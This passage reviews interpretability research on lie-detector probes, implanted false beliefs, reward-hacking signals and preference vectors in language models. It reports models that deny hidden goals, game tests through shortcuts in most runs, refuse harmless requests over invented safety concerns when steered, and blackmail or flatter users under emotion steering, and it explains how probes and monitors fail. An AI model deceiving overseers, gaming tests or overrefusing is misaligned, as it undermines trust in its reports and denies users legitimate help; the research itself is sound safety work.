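von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for other properties that such probes might follow. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who believes that the sun circles the Earth. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says. A flat-earther's reply is a lie by this definition even if the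 model has no intention to deceive anyone.

In the first column of results, each reply follows the system prompt that produced it, so you can tell from the prompt alone which replies are true. In the second, true and false replies both follow the character's prompt. In the other columns, the probe has to rank a true answer above a false one that is more probable, agrees with what a character privately believes, or obeys an instruction. In the obedience test, for example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]". All figures are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

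| Training data | Own prompts | Same prompt | Probability | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated facts, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Apollo's honest and deceptive pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Apollo's role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
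| von Klinski and colleagues' new mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on Apollo's pairs did well until both kinds of reply had the same prompt, which supports the suspicion that it relied partly on the prompt. All four older probes in the table ranked wrong answers that followed the prompt above right answers that didn't. The new training mixture adds questions for which the system prompt calls for the wrong answer, so that obedience no longer goes with truth. Its perfect scores in the last three columns are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues concede, because they designed the training data to pass those tests. The score of 0.976 is more informative because it shows that a single direction separates what the ordinary assistant would accept from what a flat-earther would say, even when the prompt casts the model as a flat-earther.

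There are probably more misleading properties to find. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the last three tests but had an AUROC of 0.171 when true and false replies shared a character's prompt.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the problem of intention by looking for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, most of which contain evidence of whether the last reply is false. They then tested the probes on replies whose text doesn't reveal whether they are false. Two fine-tuned models deny having the same hidden goal in similar words, but only one was trained to have it. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It is a small neural network that combines many layers and tokens, so the result is not evidence of a single direction.

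Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 for five, just over 0.80 for two and 0.63 for one. The median was 0.908, so on these models the probe worked about as well as a method that uses only the output, which had a median of 0.913. That method asks the model whether it has answered truthfully and compares the probabilities of an admission and a denial.

One of the eight models promotes a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, when the system prompt says the user is a business customer, and denies having this goal. With customers on the free plan, it behaves like the original model. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of its denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to customers on the free plan. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona active on the free plan "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the same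 weights can support different beliefs depending on the persona, and a probe can miss a goal because the persona that has it is not active.

### What changes when a model plays Darwin?

Benjamin Sturgeon, David Demitri Africa and Sid Black studied this possibility with historical characters in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* Their 15 personas are ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five types of people from particular eras. For each persona, they wrote 120 claims that are false today but that the persona would have accepted, such as the claim that light waves travel through an invisible "ether". A matching set covers the same topics with false claims that the persona would also have rejected. Comparing the two sets helps show whether fine-tuning simply makes all falsehoods look truer.

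They induced the personas in several ways. The simplest were a system prompt and a list of biographical facts. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 questions answered in character. Open Character Training is more elaborate. The researchers write a short description of the character's voice and worldview, train the model to prefer replies that fit the description over its own ordinary replies, and then train it on passages in which the character reflects on itself.

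For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. The resulting Llama 3.3 70B gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions.

The probe was a logistic regression fitted to Marks and Tegmark's statements. Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model and scaled it so that known falsehoods averaged 0 and known truths averaged 1. They also tested behavior by presenting a claim as the model's own earlier statement, replying "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recording whether the model stood by it. In a separate test, they asked questions whose answers depend on the claim and checked whether the model used it in its reasoning.

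| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning made the model answer as the character about 98% of the time when asked who it was, but it barely changed the truth signal for the character's false claims, which rose only from about 0.38 to 0.43. The starting value was already well above that of the average falsehood, presumably because the claims sound plausible. Truths that the persona would have accepted scored 0.86. When challenged, the model often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character. It did not give in to every challenge, since it defended 64.9% of those truths.

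The three rows are only partly comparable. For emergent misalignment, the shift of +0.28 applies to claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them, while the 56% covers 390 false claims in 13 categories, some of them neutral. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the +0.124 in one place as a shift and in another as the gap between claims the persona would have accepted and claims it would have rejected, measured at layer 30. They measured the shift for emergent misalignment at layer 56, where the gap for character training was +0.201. The table is therefore good evidence that persona fine-tuning produces the smallest shift, but weak evidence about the size of the difference between the other two. In Qwen 3 8B, the three shifts were smaller, at +0.04, +0.089 and +0.15, but came in the same order.

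Models with character training defended their claims slightly more often than the misaligned models, even though their probe scores shifted less. Within the persona models, a claim's score weakly predicted whether the model would defend it. The model defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above.

Character training also made the model deny modern truths that the persona's era would have rejected. Its denial rate rose by 37.5 percentage points, and the probe scores for these truths fell. But the scores fell only with the newly fitted probes, not with the original model's probe. The new truth direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40 with the old one, so it is hard to say whether the model represented these claims as less true or the new probe was partly measuring something else. The rise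 in scores for claims the persona accepted is more reliable, because it appeared with both probes.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained characters with the same recipe and number of examples as the misaligned models, and misalignment still moved the claims further, so extra training alone does not explain its larger effect. They suggest that role-play selects a character the model can already produce, while emergent misalignment alters the model's worldview. They tested claims of fact, not what a model prefers under an evil persona. For prompts and light fine-tuning, their results agree with those of von Klinski and colleagues, who used replies the models had written themselves. Both studies find that a model can fluently state a character's false beliefs while still representing them in its activations as closer to false than true.

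### Implanting a false fact

Fine-tuning can also aim to change what a model takes to be true without giving it any character. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and measured how deeply the model believed them. They chose facts that ranged from plausible to absurd:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025
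- earlier events that could have happened but didn't, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square

They compared three ways of implanting a fact. The first was a system prompt, the most convincing of 20. The second, AlphaEdit, changes selected weights directly. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on ordinary web text mixed with 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true.

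Depth of belief has three parts in their framework. Generality is whether the model applies the fact where nobody mentions it. A model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven and take it into account when it estimates a bakery's equipment maintenance spending. Robustness is whether the belief survives pressure, such as an instruction to answer from first principles because the model was "just finetuned on something false", or a four-turn debate with another model. The third part is whether the activations for the implanted fact resemble those for genuine knowledge.

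AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. With the system prompt, the model generalised the fact well but often abandoned it under pressure. With synthetic documents, most facts passed both tests, and up to 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made little difference. The egregious facts remained brittle. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

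For the third part, Slocum and colleagues first applied an ordinary truth probe to pairs of answers, one matching the implanted fact and the other matching the real one. Whether the fact was implanted with a system prompt or synthetic documents, the probe usually rated the implanted answer true and the real one false, except for the most egregious facts. A system prompt arguing for a fact presents it as true, while a persona prompt, such as a description of Darwin, only specifies who is speaking. This could explain why persona prompts had only a small effect, since Schouten and colleagues found that truth scores depend on the premises in the prompt.

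It also shows why one probe reading is not enough. The probe classified the facts from system prompts as true, but the model abandoned them under pressure.

A stricter test is whether any direction can separate implanted falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and added 20 that they had not implanted. For each fact, they fitted a probe to the other 59 and tested it on that one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, a probe could not succeed just by detecting implantation. The probes identified most of the false facts, even those implanted through synthetic documents. The exceptions were all the events dated after the training data ended and three of the five earlier events, which the probes could not distinguish from genuine knowledge.

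A model can represent false claims differently from true ones without disbelieving them. When Slocum and colleagues examined the probe with a sparse autoencoder, they found features for truth and falsehood, but also for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have relied on that difference.

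### Does a model know that it is cheating?

Reward hacking means satisfying a training reward or a test through a shortcut, such as finding the answer key, without doing what its designers wanted. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three of the most capable open models did this in 50% to 96% of runs on three common tests of AI agents, depending on the model and the test. These figures include runs in which a model copied a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently.

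Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, took a difference in means over simple, artificial code examples to find a direction that accompanies this behavior. They report that the probes they then built to detect the signal generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. The title describes models as knowing, but the summary of results puts "know" in quotation marks.

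To work out what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for internet texts that activate it strongly. One describes manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another describes a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, and hid information in the maps to make the photographs easier to reconstruct. These texts have little in common with the code examples beyond the idea of gaming a measure, so they are good evidence that the direction represents that idea and not a quirk of the code.

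These results are weaker evidence that the model represents its own action as cheating. The signal was also strong when the model processed the passage about computer manufacturers, although it was not cheating then. A high reading during a task could therefore mean only that the task contains material associated with cheating, such as a prompt full of references to hidden tests. A comparison like the one between identical denials would help to separate these explanations. The same agent could copy the same solution in two runs, one where the instructions allow copying and one where they forbid it. If the signal rose only when copying was forbidden, it would be tracking rule-breaking.

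In the ordinary sense of knowledge, a person who knows that an action is cheating can say so when asked, may hide it, and would draw conclusions about what the resulting score is worth. Slocum and colleagues look for this kind of connection in beliefs about facts when they test generality and robustness, and one could adapt their tests to beliefs about the model's own conduct. Steering could show whether the signal affects what the agent does next. Researchers could also check with methods that put activations into words, which some already use to look for unspoken suspicion of being tested.

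The examples support the claim that models represent the concept of gaming a measure and that this representation is active when they game one. That is enough for a monitor, which only has to flag the right runs. Saying that a model "knows" it is gaming a measure also implies that it applies the concept to its own action, and the representation's strong response to texts about other people's cheating cannot establish that.

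## Do models represent how events affect people's well-being?

Researchers have used labelled texts, linear probes and steering to test whether models represent how good or bad an event is for the people involved. These are mostly the same tools they used to study truth, but a truth direction doesn't measure well-being, since a true statement can describe something terrible. Labels are also harder to get, because no reference book lists how unpleasant an experience is, such as eating a sour apple.

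### Ranking everyday events

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset with a part on utilitarianism, the theory that everyone should have as much well-being as possible. This part uses pleasantness as a stand-in for well-being. Paid online workers wrote short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person described, judging as a typical person from the US would. Seven other workers checked each ranking, and the researchers kept it only if a majority agreed. One of the roughly 23,000 pairs compares eating an apple that looks sweet but tastes sour with the less pleasant experience of eating a Tide pod, a capsule of laundry detergent. A model scores each scenario separately and gets the pair right if the more pleasant scenario scores higher.

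Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, asked whether models acquire such a scale without training on the rankings. They turned each scenario into an embedding, a single list of numbers from a model's last layer, and rescaled each entry to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they found the principal components and fitted a logistic regression. With only the first component, it has the form

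P(S is more pleasant than T) = sigmoid(a × [score(S) − score(T)] + b),

where the score is a scenario's position along that component. The labels affect only a and b, so they determine which end of the component counts as pleasant but not where it points.

With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, this method ranked 73.9% of the test pairs correctly. BERT-large, an older model that Hendrycks's team had fine-tuned on all the training pairs, reached 74.6%. The best result with 300 components was 81.84%, close to the best fine-tuned model's 81.9%, but that regression learns 300 weights from about 14,000 labelled pairs, so it is an ordinary supervised probe. The 73.9% is also a favorable case, since the researchers tried 14 models, five prompt templates and two ways of comparing scenarios.

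Single mode computes principal components from the embeddings of individual scenarios, and paired mode computes them from the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. Suppose the embeddings vary more by topic, such as work or food, than by pleasantness. In single mode, the first component would capture topic. In paired mode, if both scenarios in a pair share a topic, the subtraction cancels it and the first component would capture pleasantness. In practice, paired mode was only slightly better on average, and the 73.9% result came from single mode.

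Larger models never did worse than smaller ones from the same family when the regression used 300 components, but they sometimes did worse when it used only one, as in the DeBERTa family. This could happen if a larger model's activations contain just as much information about pleasantness but vary more along some other direction, which would then become the first component.

Freire and colleagues contrast their best result with the 88% that GPT-4 achieved through prompting. That figure comes from *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* by Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), who used only 100 pairs from a harder test set, so its margin of error is about six percentage points either way. They also showed GPT-4 both scenarios together and asked it to give an explanation before choosing, which is probably easier than scoring each scenario on its own.

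### Steering and removing the direction

The embedding results don't show whether a model uses the information. Zou and colleagues tested this on the same dataset with LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, using representation reading and its template about happiness. They compared five ways of finding a direction on three tests:

- **Classification:** how often the direction ranks a pair correctly.
- **Steering:** they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and let the model write 40 more tokens, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. The steering worked if a separate sentiment classifier rated the first continuation as more positive.
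- **Removal:** how much accuracy falls after they delete the activations' component along the direction.

The direction found by logistic regression classified best but barely changed the continuations when used for steering, much like the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark fitted by logistic regression in a model of the same size. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love" gave a direction that classified and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. Difference in means did best overall on the three tests of classification, steering and removal, and principal components and clustering also did well on all three.

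The researchers also checked whether the readings stay accurate when a user suggests a wrong answer. They added a sentence in which the user guesses at random how happy the scenario is. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after adding this sentence. To get the models' own ratings, they asked the models for one of seven phrases from "Very low" to "Very high" and averaged the phrases' values, weighted by probability.

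| LLaMA-2-Chat model | Model's own rating | Reading at the last token | Reading at the word "happiness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 80.3 → 57.7 | 79.2 → 67.8 | 76.5 → 74.6 |
| 13B | 78.7 → 66.6 | 80.4 → 71.7 | 78.6 → 76.9 |
| 70B | 83.9 → 73.3 | 79.4 → 73.5 | 79.6 → 79.1 |

Without the misleading guess, the models' own ratings were about as accurate as the readings, so reading the activations had little advantage over using the ratings. With the guess, the ratings became much less accurate, but the accuracy of the reading at "happiness" hardly changed. Accuracy fell more at the last token, probably because the reading there partly reflects the answer the model is about to give.

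If a model has separate representations of utility and probability, they should combine to give risk. Zou and colleagues had another model write five plausible consequences for each action, then computed

risk = Σ P(consequence) × max(0, −U(consequence)),

with readings from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B for the probability P and the utility U. On a logarithmic scale, the result rose roughly in line with a direct reading of risk, most clearly in the earlier layers. This could mean that the concepts fit together as they should, but alarming words in the scenarios and their consequences could also push both readings in the same direction.

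### Pleasant events or pleasant words?

Workers wrote these scenarios to differ in pleasantness, and Freire and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such data is a form of supervision. On ordinary web text, the first component would probably capture something else, such as topic. Their result shows that pleasantness can be read from the embeddings with a weighted sum, but not that pleasantness is among the most prominent things the models represent.

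A more serious worry is that the direction measures sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the wording is, rather than what happens to the person. This is plausible given how well the simplest baseline that Hendrycks and colleagues tried performed. It averages the word vectors in a scenario, ignoring word order, and learns a linear score from the average. It ranked 67.9% of the ordinary test pairs correctly, six points below the first component of text-embedding-ada-002, though the baseline had learned from all the training labels.

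They also built a harder test set from the examples that two small language models did worst on. On these pairs, word averaging fell to 42.6% and BERT-large fell to 49.1%, which is about chance. Part of this drop comes from how the examples were selected, because the small models were related to BERT. Still, much of BERT-large's 74.6% on the ordinary test seems to come from cues that fail on harder pairs, so a similar score on that test is weak evidence that a model has a concept of well-being. GPT-4 scored 88% on the harder set. If it had not seen the dataset in training, this suggests that a more capable model can judge events by more than their wording.

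A fine-tuned model's scores can depend heavily on wording. RoBERTa-large gave "My cup is half full" a utility of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7, although both describe the same cup. It also rated winning $100,000 at 15.2, winning $101,000 at 14.9 and winning $101,101 at 11.5.

Zou's steering test can't settle the matter, because a sentiment classifier judged the continuations. A direction for cheerful language would have passed it too.

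A useful test keeps the wording fixed and changes only how serious the event is. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. To find a direction for each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories per word, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed directions along which activations varied strongly in emotionally neutral text. Then they gave the model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain, and varied only the number of milligrams. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active as the dose rose to life-threatening levels.

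The words stay the same, so positive or negative wording cannot explain this. The model must have used its knowledge of safe doses. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, found the same kind of response to changing numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, so it doesn't require a model as large as Claude. These responses are better evidence than the ETHICS scores that models represent how harmful an event is, though they come from a handful of templates rather than thousands of varied scenarios.

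### Whose well-being?

The "afraid" reading probably doesn't measure how the user feels, because someone who has taken too much Tylenol for a sore back may be calm. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their directions track whichever emotion is relevant at a given token, not the lasting state of one person. They took the readings just before the model's reply. At that point, the "loving" direction was also active for all 12 emotional test messages, from a child's first steps to a break-in, which they link to the assistant's tendency to answer with empathy. A reading taken there may therefore mix the user's situation with the tone of the coming reply.

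ETHICS avoids part of this problem because its rankings are about the person in the scenario, but they are other people's guesses about a typical American. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used ratings from the people who had lived through the events. Their dataset has 6,800 short descriptions, each with the writer's emotion and 23 ratings, including how pleasant the event was and who was responsible for it. Linear probes couldn't predict the ratings from early layers but predicted them well from later ones.

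For steering, the researchers wanted to change pleasantness without changing the other ratings. They took the pleasantness direction v and removed everything that a weighted sum of the other rating directions could reproduce:

z = v − (projection of v onto the other directions).

Adding z, the direction for pleasantness, at layer 9 of the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B made the model name joy and pride more often as the emotion of the writer of a description. Subtracting it led to more answers of sadness, guilt and anger. Changing the direction for other people's responsibility shifted answers between anger and guilt. The model therefore seems to combine how pleasant an event was with who caused it when it infers an emotion. However, Tak and colleagues analysed only descriptions for which the model had named the writer's emotion correctly.

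Models also seem to distinguish harm to themselves from harm to users. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports readings from 25 models, taken just before each one replied. The table gives average scores in standard deviations, calculated separately for each model.

| Content of the message | Pain axis | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| Praise, compassion or validation | −0.03 | −0.65 | −0.36 |
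| User's suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.30 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.32 |

A direction for "bad for someone" would give high scores to both harm to the model and a user's suffering. The pain axis puts a user's suffering below neutral messages, while fear and sadness are highest for the user's suffering. Part of the 1.03 gap on the pain axis between harm to the model and a user's suffering may come from whom the message is about. If the kind messages are directed at the model, as the harmful ones are, they are a better comparison. The gap between harm and kindness is 0.46, less than half as large. Whatever the cause, a monitor that used the pain axis as a general measure of harm would miss distressed users.

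### From a pleasant moment to a satisfying life

Pleasantness in the moment is only a small part of well-being. A vaccination hurts but may prevent years of illness, and the ETHICS rankings cover only the pain. They also mostly concern events that people almost anywhere would rank the same way. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, reports that GPT-4o answered 93.4% of the utilitarianism questions correctly when prompted, compared with 59.7% for GPT-4o mini. So the ability to rank events by pleasantness is not limited to American rankings, but a cheaper model from the same company can largely lack it.

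Life satisfaction is a broader measure. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee et al., 2025) tested how well four models could estimate it on a scale from 0 to 10. The models were given profiles of 64,000 survey respondents in 64 countries, including their income, health, education and sense of freedom. Their average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points. A linear regression fitted to 80% of the respondents had an average error of 1.37 points on the rest. The largest difference between a model and the regression, 0.43 points, is about as big as the effect of losing a job or getting married.

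The models captured the broad influence of income and health, but they underweighted income and freedom, and most overweighted education. They also missed most of the differences between countries. After adjustment for individual circumstances, actual country effects ranged from 2.1 points below the US to 1.0 above, while the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the US. Telling Claude 3.5 Haiku that life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa reduced its errors there but also changed its predictions for Latin America.

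To find out why the models make such errors, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave them fabricated research papers. One set reported that listening to unicorn voices made people more satisfied and that having a dinosaur companion made them less so. The researchers then asked about things the papers hadn't mentioned but whose wording fell between the two, such as befriending creatures that speak in riddles. Three of the models predicted gradually less satisfaction as the wording moved from the unicorn example towards the dinosaur one, and reversing the papers' findings reversed the pattern. Claude's predictions changed little. The other three apparently treated similar wording as evidence of a similar effect on people's lives. This is a version of the sentiment problem in a setting where nobody can use common sense to check the answer.

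These figures measure what the models state, not what their activations contain. The regression also had the advantage of being fitted to more than 50,000 respondents' answers. A probe fitted to the same answers might do better than the models' own estimates, as the Bank of England researchers found for unemployment and company assets. The probe would still need answers from the countries where it was to be used, because satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries. A probe fitted only to richer countries would probably underestimate how much extra income raises satisfaction in poorer ones.

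## Do models represent what they themselves prefer?

A model can represent an overdose as dangerous for a user without favoring any outcome itself. To look for a model's own preferences, researchers need labels for which outcomes it favors. Asking the model is unreliable, because developers train assistants how to answer such questions, and a model's choices can contradict its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o's choices between numbers of lives in different countries implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

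### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues describe two outcomes to a model, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and ask which it would prefer. The model must answer A or B. They ask each question with the options in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" cancels out. They then count how often the model picks each outcome.

They then look for utilities that would produce these counts. They assume that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next in a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is then

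P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose a model chooses a parrot over a kayak 84% of the time, and a kayak over a stapler 84% of the time. Give each outcome a variance of 0.5, so that the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1, and set the kayak's mean utility to 0. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84, the parrot's mean utility is 1 and the stapler's is −1. Φ(2) is about 0.98, so the model should choose the parrot over the stapler 98% of the time, a prediction about a choice not used to calculate the utilities. If it does, one scale describes its preferences among all three. If it usually chooses the stapler over the parrot, its preferences form a cycle, and no set of utilities can reproduce them.

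The variance describes how consistently the model ranks an outcome. If the kayak's variance were 3.5 instead of 0.5, the square root would be 2, and the model would choose the parrot over the kayak only 69% of the time, even though the means had not changed.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities for 500 outcomes to the choices of 23 models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, and the fitted utilities predicted other choices more accurately than in small models. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the mean (μ) and variance (σ²) of each outcome's utility from the model's activations for that outcome alone, and used these values to predict the model's choices. The probe-based predictions were more accurate in larger models, where they were nearly as accurate as predictions from the utilities fitted directly to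 the choices.

This is good evidence that activations contain enough information to predict a model's choices, but weaker evidence that the model represents utility. A probe could learn from the labels how much the model values money, animals or human lives, and add up the values of those an outcome mentions. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models have more similar utilities, perhaps because their training data overlap, so a probe's output may partly reflect how people usually write about an outcome.

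The choices were also hypothetical. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports that several independent measures of what is good or bad for a model agree more closely in larger models. But *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) cites a study in which models' preferences about outcomes specific to AI were often inconsistent.

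### Three tests of a preference vector

A representation of an ice cream as good is evaluative, unlike a representation of it as cold, which only describes it. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for calling a representation evaluative. It must predict what the model prefers, it must change when that preference changes, and steering it must change what the model chooses.

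Researchers gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and let the models choose which task in each pair to carry out. The pool of 6,000 tasks included everyday requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. The researchers fitted a utility to each task, then trained a linear probe to predict that utility from the activation at the marker that closes the user's turn. They call the probe's weights the preference vector.

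On new tasks, predicted and measured utilities correlated at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers trained on 13 topics and tested on a fourteenth, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. For comparison, they fitted a probe to a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text's content into a list of numbers and has no part in the choice. This probe's predictions were less accurate, and the gap was larger on new topics.

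To test whether the probe's reading follows a change in preference, the researchers kept the task the same and changed the instructions before it. With prompts such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", changes in the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. In a stricter version, the prompt was a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence varied, such as whether the person was fascinated by TED talks on AI or found them painfully dull. A probe that detected only the topic could not have distinguished the two versions, since both mentioned it. When the researchers compared them, the matching task ranked first among 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

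They also had Gemma play an evil character. They paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics, inserted a reply that carried out each task, and read the activation at the end of the reply. The table gives the average score of the harmful tasks minus that of the harmless ones.

| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
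| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the preference vector rated harmful tasks above harmless ones, but the text encoder did not. An instruction to lie, however, did reverse the encoder's scores for true and false statements. The encoder's gap between harmful and harmless tasks also shrank by about two-thirds under the persona, so the wording of the conversation may explain part of the change in Gemma. The preference vector's ratings reversed only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's turn, and at both positions in Qwen, the vector's gap shrank without changing sign. The cheese and biography tests worked in both models, so they are better evidence that the vector's reading follows preferences in general.

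For the causal test, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to the tokens of the first task in a pair and subtracted it from the tokens of the second. As they raised the strength from −6% to +6% of the activations' average size, Gemma's rate of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless. When they steered only one of two harmless tasks, they could stop Gemma from choosing it but could do little to make Gemma choose it more often, perhaps because Gemma already valued such tasks highly. The same methods had no comparable effect in Qwen, so only Gemma passed all three tests.

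The vector affects more than choices between tasks. Adding it throughout a prompt raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made the model refuse harmless requests over invented safety concerns. Adding it also made Gemma turn down some work as beneath it, so the vector does not simply make the model say yes. Gilg and colleagues found several perpendicular directions that also predicted preferences on tasks like those in the training data.

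### A preference probe that detects truth

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, although Gilg and colleagues never trained it on truth labels. They tested it on 500 true and 500 false common-knowledge statements that both models could judge correctly. They either asked the model to say each statement or inserted it as the model's reply. True statements scored higher by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82.

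The vector may not represent truth. Developers train assistants to be truthful, so the default assistant probably disfavors saying something false. How much the assistant favors saying a statement is therefore another property that a truth probe might follow, and ordinary datasets cannot separate it from truth. Gilg and colleagues cite a study by Lu, Song and Wang, who report that a single axis in Qwen2.5-14B controls value judgements, sentiment and the verification of facts.

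Personas can help separate the two. When a prompt described Gemma as a compulsive liar, the gap at the end of the user's turn went from +1.9 to −1.84, so false statements scored higher. But in the study of Darwin and other historical characters, persona fine-tuning hardly changed an ordinary truth probe's scores. The models and personas were different, but the same check would work on any truth probe. If the probe's ordering of true and false statements reverses when the model plays a liar, the probe is not reading a fact about the world that stays fixed across personas. It could be reading what the persona favors or would count as true.

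### The model's preference or the persona's?

The preference vector comes from the default assistant's choices, so it might only predict what that assistant would choose. Gilg and colleagues tested this by applying it to Gemma's activations under six other personas and comparing its predictions with each persona's choices. The evil persona is the clearest case because its utilities correlate at −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that merely reproduced the assistant's preferences would do worse than chance. The preference vector's predictions correlated at +0.24 with the evil persona's utilities.

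This correlation is evidence of a shared representation, but it is weak and accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. Steering gave a stronger result, raising the share of choices for the steered task from about 5% to 95% on average across the six personas. It could also make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, which is hard to explain if the vector only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

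Transfer was less consistent when researchers had trained a persona into the weights. A probe from the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B predicted the preferences of all 11 fine-tuned characters better than the assistant's own utilities did. But probes did not transfer in either direction between the ordinary Qwen-3.5-122B and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to compress the preferences of different personas into a shared space, while a larger one can represent them separately.

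Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that probes trained on several personas converge on preferences of the model's own. The probes might have converged if a single agent with its own preferences were playing every persona. The preference vector is therefore best understood as a measure of what the active persona favors. In ordinary use that persona is the assistant, so it is easy to mistake the assistant's preferences for the model's.

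### Emotion concepts

Steering a model's emotion representations can also change its preferences. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) recounts that when Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along emotion directions, its preferences changed, as did how often it committed blackmail, hacked rewards or flattered users. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behavior that is modeled on that of people under an emotion and that representations of the emotion concept help to produce. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

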